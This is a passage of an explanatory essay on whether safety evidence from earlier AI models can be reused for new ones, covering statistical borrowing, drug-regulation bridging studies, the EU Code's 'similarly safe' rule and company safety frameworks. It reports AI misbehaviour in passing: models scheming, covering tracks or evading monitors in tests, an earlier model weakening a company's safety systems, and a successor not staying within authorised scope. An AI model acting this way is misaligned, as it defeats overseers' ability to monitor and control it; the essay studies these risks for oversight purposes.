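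Borrowing an untreated arm is riskier with language models because the rate of misaligned outcomes without an intervention can change so much between generations. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol had 18.8% misaligned outcomes without the written policy, and GPT-6 Astra had 3.0% with it. Using Sol as the untreated arm for Astra would have suggested that the policy reduced misaligned outcomes by 15.8 percentage points, but its measured effect on Astra was 0.4 points. The FDA notes that borrowing a randomised comparison usually requires fewer and more plausible assumptions than borrowing a control group alone.

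Without an untreated arm, the developer can still show that the treated target's remaining rate of bad behaviour is below the limit, which may be all the release requires. But they cannot show that the intervention lowered the rate, and they don't know how much the rate would rise if later fine-tuning weakened the intervention.

### Combining the target test with earlier results

Results from other models can add to a test on the target, but the developer has to give them the right weight. The forecast from the eight backbones described earlier was an effect of −6.25 points with a standard deviation of 4.85. Suppose the target test then gives +2 with a standard error of 2. If both follow bell curves, the best combined estimate weights each by one over its variance:

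(−6.25 / 4.85² + 2 / 2²) / (1 / 4.85² + 1 / 2²) ≈ +0.8.

The forecast gets about 15% of the weight. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 1.85 and implies a chance of about 67% that the intervention harms the target. The chance would be 84% based on the target test alone.

The answer is very different if the developer assumes that the intervention has the same true effect on every model. The eight results then give an estimate of −6.25 with a standard error of only 0.71, and they get 89% of the weight. The combined estimate is about −5.3, and harm looks almost impossible, even though the only test on the model to be released gave a worse result with the intervention than without it.

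Converting the earlier evidence into prompts shows how much the assumption of one shared effect overstates it. If a standard error of 2 takes about 700 prompts per arm, the forecast is worth roughly 120 prompts per arm on the target, but assuming one shared effect would make it worth 5,600. The FDA describes the same danger in children's trials, where adult results taken at full value would already meet the usual criteria for success before any child was tested, and would often overwhelm the children's data.

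Correctly weighted evidence from earlier models can still decide a close case. If the target test had given −3 instead of +2, the chance of harm would be 6.7% from that test alone and 3.0% after adding the forecast. The intervention would then meet a rule requiring a 95% probability of benefit only with the forecast included. Relying on the forecast in this way is reasonable only if the developer chose it before the test and included every source model, not just those on which the intervention worked.

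### Priors that discount conflicting data

In Bayesian statistics, the forecast that goes into such a calculation is called a prior. Even a careful prior can be wrong about a new model, so statisticians have ways to reduce its influence. The simplest is the power prior, which multiplies the amount of earlier evidence by a fixed factor between 0 and 1. A factor of about 0.02 would make the 5,600 prompts above count as 120. The factor stays the same even if the new data contradict the old.

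A robust mixture prior adjusts itself. The developer gives a weight w to the forecast and the rest to a vague alternative that allows for a wide range of effects. After the test, the forecast's weight becomes

w_new = w × m_old / (w × m_old + (1 − w) × m_vague),

where m_old and m_vague measure how probable the test result was under the forecast and under the alternative. If the forecast made the result very unlikely, it loses most of its weight.

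The table shows the result for w = 0.8 and an alternative centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Earlier evidence used | Weight of the forecast after the test | Combined effect, in points | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | +2.0 | 84% |
| Forecast with variation between models | fixed at 100% | +0.8 | 67% |
| The same, in a robust mixture | 70% | +1.1 | 72% |
| One shared effect assumed | fixed at 100% | −5.3 | almost 0% |
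| The same, in a robust mixture | 1% | +1.8 | 83% |

The mixture changes the forecast little when the forecast already allows for variation between models, but it almost completely corrects a forecast that wrongly assumes the intervention has the same effect on every model.

The alternative must not be too wide. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, warn that a very wide alternative makes any particular result improbable, so the old data can gain weight even when they conflict with the new. If the alternative's standard deviation were 100 points instead of 10, the weight of the forecast in the third row would rise from 80% before the test to 96%, instead of falling to 70%. Weru and colleagues also found that the centre of the alternative can strongly affect the error rates, and that no borrowing method is best in every situation.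 The developer should therefore fix these choices in advance and show how the decision changes under other reasonable ones.

### Bridging studies in drug regulation

Drug regulators have a procedure for a similar problem, deciding whether trials in one part of the world can support approval in another. In 1998, regulators and drug companies from the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on a guideline called ICH E5, which the FDA published in the United States as *Guidance on Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998). A revised version is still in effect in Europe, according to EMA's *ICH E5 (R1) Ethnic factors in the acceptability of foreign clinical data*.

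Under the guideline, the company first needs a complete set of trials that meets the new region's standards, wherever they took place. The regulator then asks only for the extra data it needs to judge whether the results apply to the new population. A study that provides these data is called a bridging study.

The size of the bridging study depends on how likely the drug is to act differently. The company may need no study if the drug is insensitive to ethnic differences and medical practice is similar. If the drug is sensitive but belongs to a familiar class, a short study of a marker such as blood pressure may be enough. A controlled trial is usually necessary when the right dose is in doubt, medical practice differs or the class is unfamiliar. If the bridging study shows similar effects, the company can rely on the foreign trials. If a different dose gives a similar result, it can often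 still rely on them after adjusting the dose. If the study fails to confirm safety and efficacy, the company has to run further trials. To detect serious side effects that occur in about 1% of patients, the guideline suggests studying about 300 patients, the same number as in the calculation for prompts.

A developer could treat thorough tests on source models as the foreign trials and a smaller test on the target as the bridging study. According to the guideline, drugs are likely to vary more if their effect changes steeply with the dose or if the body breaks them down through a single pathway. By rough analogy, the developer should run a larger test on the target if a steering vector works only in a narrow range of strengths or a training method relies on one ability of the model.

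The comparison with bridging studies fails in several ways, though. A bridging study adds to evidence that already meets the new region's standards, while the evidence for a safety intervention is often a few papers on small open models. The drug is also the same substance in both regions, whereas a retrained model or a converted steering vector is new each time. Regulators can draw on long experience with related drugs and known differences in metabolism, but nobody has comparable knowledge of which differences between backbones matter. Deciding that an intervention is "insensitive" therefore runs into the extrapolator's circle.

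The results of a bridging study in medicine also stay useful for longer, because populations change slowly, whereas developers may replace a model within months. The guideline exists largely to avoid repeating long trials on people. Doctors cannot undo a treatment and start again, as Wang points out, but a model can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier answers. For a system prompt, a filter or a steering vector, a full confirmatory test may therefore cost little more than a bridging study, so the developer has little reason to run only the bridging study. Bridging makes more sense for expensive training methods, where every additional arm means training the model again.

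## What release rules accept as evidence from another model

Drug regulators have a guideline for when a company may rely on trials from another population. The nearest equivalent for AI models is a European Union rule that lets a developer skip some outside checks if a new model is about as safe as one already assessed. Company frameworks and American state laws leave more of the decision to the developer.

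### The European rule on similar models

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have extra duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms specific to models with such capabilities. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this group. The Commission enforces these duties, including through fines, from August 2, 2026.

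Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The European Commission's official page for the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta and Alibaba, the developers of Llama and Qwen, are not on the list.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires a full assessment before release. The developer must identify the risks, analyse them by testing the model, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards if they are not. It must then send a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.

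An appendix to the chapter relaxes some duties for a model that resembles a "safe reference model". A model can serve as the reference for a particular risk under these conditions:

1. Its developer has completed the full assessment and found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the chapter came out meets this condition automatically.
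2. The developer of the new model has enough visibility into the reference model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards and access to tools. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models. For other models, it assumes it only if the developer has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

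The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it meets a further set of conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
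3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect an increase.

The developer must make these comparisons separately for each risk. The Code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A new model could be similar to its reference for weapons but not for cyberattacks. If the reference later no longer qualifies, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

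Developers will almost always need the margin of error in the benchmark condition. A new model that is exactly as capable as the reference will score higher on about half of the benchmarks by chance. With ten independent benchmarks, it has only about a 0.1% chance of scoring no higher on any of them. The Code does not specify the size of this margin of error. It also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, which should make the comparison stricter.

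### The checks that a similar model can skip

| Duty | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by independent outside evaluators | Yes, unless the developer cannot find qualified ones | No |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Yes | No |
| Updated Model Report every six months | Yes, for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | No, if the model is similar for every identified risk |
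| Published summary of the Model Report | Yes, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | No |

The developer still has to assess the new model and explain in its Model Report how both models meet the conditions, so evidence from the reference model can't replace all tests on the new one. The rule mainly removes scrutiny by outsiders, who would be more likely than the developer to question whether the two models are alike.

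METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template for safety frameworks that companies can use to adopt the rule (METR, 2025). The template draws mainly on the Code and has a separate section on similarly safe or safer models.

### A smaller sibling, a successor and another company's model

The rule fits best when a developer has fully assessed a large model and wants to release a smaller one from the same family. The developer has full visibility into both, and the smaller model will usually score lower on tests of dangerous skills. But it may behave less safely, as smaller models did in the Gemma family. If the developer hosts the large model but publishes the small one's weights, users can also remove its safeguards. The Code lists vulnerability to safeguard removal as a source of risk, so the developer would need to account for this difference between the models.

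A successor is usually more capable than the model it replaces, so it will often fail the benchmark condition. For example, GPT-6 Astra is a better hacker than GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol could hardly serve as its reference for cyberattacks. Sol would also be difficult to use as a reference for loss of control, because Astra is less likely to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The Code gives less legible reasoning as an example of a change that the AI Office needs to know about. A minor update that only makes a model cheaper to run has a much better chance of qualifying.

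Another company's closed model will rarely qualify as a reference, because the developer of the new model would need its weights and the other information required for a full assessment. Open weights remove only part of this obstacle, since the developer may still know little about the training data or the safeguards. An open model published in 2024 meets the condition about prior assessment even if nobody assessed it under the Code. This exception carries limited risk, because the new model must score no higher than the old one, and few new frontier models would meet that requirement.

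### Whether similar scores can hide a sign reversal

The benchmark condition makes sense only for scores where higher means more dangerous, such as success at hacking tasks, so it mostly compares the two models' capabilities. Inoculation prompting and similar interventions change what a model tends to do, and can backfire without changing its score on a capability benchmark.

Adding benchmarks of bad behaviour would not solve the problem, because the developer would compare the new model with the reference when both have the intervention in place. The new model could pass this comparison even though the intervention had made it worse, as with the invented target model from the beginning.

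The condition about known differences covers tendencies and safeguards, so it could apply to the reversal. But a developer who has never run the target without the intervention does not know that the intervention makes the target worse. If the developer has read about a reversal on a related model, the danger is easier to foresee and the claim of similarity is harder to defend.

Two other requirements in the Code come closer to the comparison that is needed, and similar models are not exempt from either. In its Model Report, the developer must compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when testers have done all they can to bring out the model's abilities and tendencies. The developer must also test how well its safeguards work, and test them more thoroughly the more the release depends on them. A thorough developer would probably notice a filter or system prompt that backfires.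 It could still miss a training method that backfires, because neither requirement calls for a second copy of the model that differs only in the intervention.

The Code gives more weight to evidence of problems with other models than to evidence of success. A serious incident or near miss with a similar model can be enough to require an updated Model Report, while good results from a similar model help only if all the conditions hold. This is reasonable for safety interventions, since one that succeeded on several models could still have the opposite effect on the next.

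### When a changed model counts as a new one

Developers need the rules to define a new model so that they know whether to start a new assessment. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that any further development by the original provider of a model from the same large pretraining run is part of that model's lifecycle. Post-training by that provider therefore never creates a new model, however much it changes the model's behaviour, but a new pretraining run does.

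When a developer changes a model it has already assessed, the Code requires it to update the Model Report if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the case for the model's safety no longer holds. Such grounds include further post-training, new tools and more computation at the time of use, if these materially change what the model can do or tends to do. When such a change is deliberate, the developer has to complete the full assessment before offering the changed model to customers. It can reuse the parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

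Companies that modify someone else's model face a much looser test. According to the European Commission, they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then they only have to document the modification. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a legal commentary, reports cases in which fine-tuning with far less compute quickly changed a model's capabilities. Africa and Holmes needed only 5,000 examples to produce the dangerous behaviour in their experiments. The amount of compute is therefore a poor guide to whether an intervention needs to be tested again.

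### What the companies' own frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) bases the company's assessments on Risk Reports and provides for external review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which analyses an earlier 2026 version, says Anthropic committed to producing a report every three to six months. The reports cover all publicly deployed models and any internal models that Anthropic believes pose significant additional risks. One report can therefore apply the same evidence to several models.

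Critics object that the policy no longer binds the company firmly enough. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, summarises Nathan Calvin's complaint that version 3 abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it cannot provide enough assurance about a model's risks.

Google DeepMind reuses evidence more explicitly. It defines critical capability levels for dangerous abilities and sets an alert threshold below each one. If a model tests below the threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test will also stay below the critical level. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports this assumption from the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

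A developer can rely on an earlier model's test result for a limited time if capabilities grow at a predictable rate. Suppose the alert threshold is 20 points below the critical level and new models gain 5 points a month. A model just under the threshold then gives the developer at most four months before the next test. Safety interventions have no comparable trend. The effect of inoculation prompting did not decline gradually from Qwen and Gemma to OLMo, so a good result on one model does not show how long later models can go untested.

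OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relied more on judgement about how large a change was. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the April 2025 version as current in November 2025. That version covered every new frontier model, but incremental updates and smaller distilled models only if their capabilities rose unexpectedly. It also covered a new way of offering an existing model if the change meant the earlier report no longer reasonably applied. An internal safety group made recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decided. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

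All three approaches focus mainly on dangerous capabilities. An update that is no more capable than its predecessor may therefore receive less attention, even if a safety intervention has stopped working on it.

### State laws and proposals for stricter rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks from that model in the report. The law leaves them to explain in their own frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial, and it does not require them to test the model with and without each safeguard. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

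Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed going further. He wants companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they begin training or internally deploying a new frontier model. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would also test the models, and regulators could block both commercial releases and internal use. Under such a law, a developer could still cite results from earlier models, but it would no longer decide alone whether those results were sufficient.

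Amodei made the proposal in an essay of November 30, 2026, which also announced a delay at Anthropic. News reports differ on what was delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Mathur reports that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is also assessing major algorithmic advances for safety and ease of monitoring before using them in training. These assessments could reveal some problems before a new backbone exists.

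### How a safety case argues from a predecessor

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses experience with earlier models to support one of its main claims, that the covered models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is present throughout their behaviour and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic also relies on experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, a review of how it trained the covered models, and an assessment of their alignment.

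Experience with predecessors is therefore only one of four lines of evidence, and two of the others concern the covered models themselves, which makes the argument much stronger than one that relies on predecessors alone. But the four lines are not fully independent. If Anthropic's tests tend to miss a certain kind of misalignment, they could have missed it in both the earlier models and the new ones. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would undermine the evidence from predecessors most.

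A simpler argument, common for updates, is that the update is safe because its predecessor was safe and it scores no worse. Lee and colleagues point out that the baseline is often a system that nobody formally certified. They add that reasoning from a baseline weakens the deductive foundation of a safety case, so the conclusion comes to depend on statistics and judgement.

The argument can fail even when the predecessor was safe and the tests work equally well on both models. The predecessor may have been safe because it lacked an ability. Testing a model that cannot break into a network doesn't show whether a more capable one would choose to. Once the successor has the ability, the developer needs evidence about its behaviour or the safeguards around it, which the old safety case doesn't provide.

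Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose each update is allowed to misbehave up to 2 percentage points more often than the version before it. A model that starts at 5% could reach 15% after five updates, even though it passed every comparison. Comparing each update with the original, fully assessed model would prevent this, as would a fixed upper limit. The Code is unclear on whether a model that qualified as similarly safe can become the reference for the next one. It requires a reference to have completed the full assessment, but elsewhere refers to parts of that assessment that similar models may have skipped.

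An earlier model can make its successor more dangerous. Barrett and colleagues describe how a model already in use inside a company could weaken the company's safety systems, either on purpose or because staff rely on it too much. A later model could then exploit the weakness. The earlier model's record might still look clean, because the harm would occur only after that model was replaced.

### How outside reviewers weighed DeepMind's evidence

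Barrett and colleagues' review shows how much weaker a safety case's claim about real use can be than the test results behind it. The review examines DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm, and cited test results as evidence that Gemini lacked these abilities.

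Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the case for three months. For each ability, they judged whether the tasks measured it (proxy validity), whether Gemini had clearly done badly on them (performance), and whether this showed that Gemini lacked the ability in real use (transfer). They rated the support for each claim on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| What the evidence has to show | Stealth | Situational awareness |
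|---|---|---|
| The tasks measure the relevant ability | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| Gemini does badly on the tasks | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| Gemini lacks the ability in real use | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The most useful stealth tests had the model cover its tracks or evade a system that was watching it. But the tests mainly examined the model alone, and when deployed it may have tools, memory and other software that make stealth easier. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were also similar, because each required the model to realise that it could finish the task only by changing a configuration file.

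These ratings are judgements, and the reviewers did not turn them into probabilities because they considered the necessary estimates too subjective. The two reviewers who did the weighing found the exercise valuable but its results not directly useful. The team also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the developer's bias, and applied the standard for a release decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case for a release or meant it only as research. Their criticism therefore does not show that releasing Gemini was a mistake.

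The low rating for transfer concerns a single model, tested and used by the same company. To apply the safety case to a successor, a developer would also have to assume that the two models are alike in these abilities. That assumption would be fragile because, as the reviewers note, DeepMind is trying to improve some of these abilities, since they also make a model more useful. The reviewers recommend that a safety case state how long it remains valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

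### A successor that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October public release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the new model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

GPT-6 Astra had never taken the forbidden shortcut in OpenAI's hacking test. A safety case that relied on this result for the next version could have missed the problem, even though the version number suggests a modest update. The outcome alone does not show whether a safety intervention failed to carry over, the new model's abilities exposed an older weakness, or OpenAI tested it more severely. It does support the narrower conclusion that the predecessor's release did not establish whether its successor was ready, and that tests on the successor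 changed the decision.

### The case for reuse and the case against it

The strongest reason to accept evidence from earlier models is that full assessments take time and skilled people. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Developers often release several variants of a model at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, and assessing three variants one after another would take about three months. Qualified outside evaluators are scarce, and assessing minor variants leaves them less time for models with new abilities.

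Requiring a full assessment for every change could also make users less safe. If a developer finds a serious flaw in a released model, a fix that materially changes the model's behaviour may itself need a full assessment. During that assessment, customers would keep using the flawed version unless the developer withdrew it.

The main argument against reusing evidence from another model is that the conditions for reuse depend on what the developer already knows. A model qualifies only if its developer knows of no difference between the two models that would increase the risk, and once it qualifies, the developer can skip the outside evaluation that might have found one. This is a legal version of the extrapolator's circle. The developer also has a commercial interest in concluding that the two models are similar.

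Saving the cost of new tests is a much weaker reason to accept evidence from another model for a safety intervention than for a whole assessment. Test designs and descriptions of how an attacker might misuse a model depend little on the underlying model, so a developer can often reuse them. Testing a model with and without a system prompt or filter is inexpensive, so a regulator would mainly have to decide how similar two models must be when the intervention is a training method.
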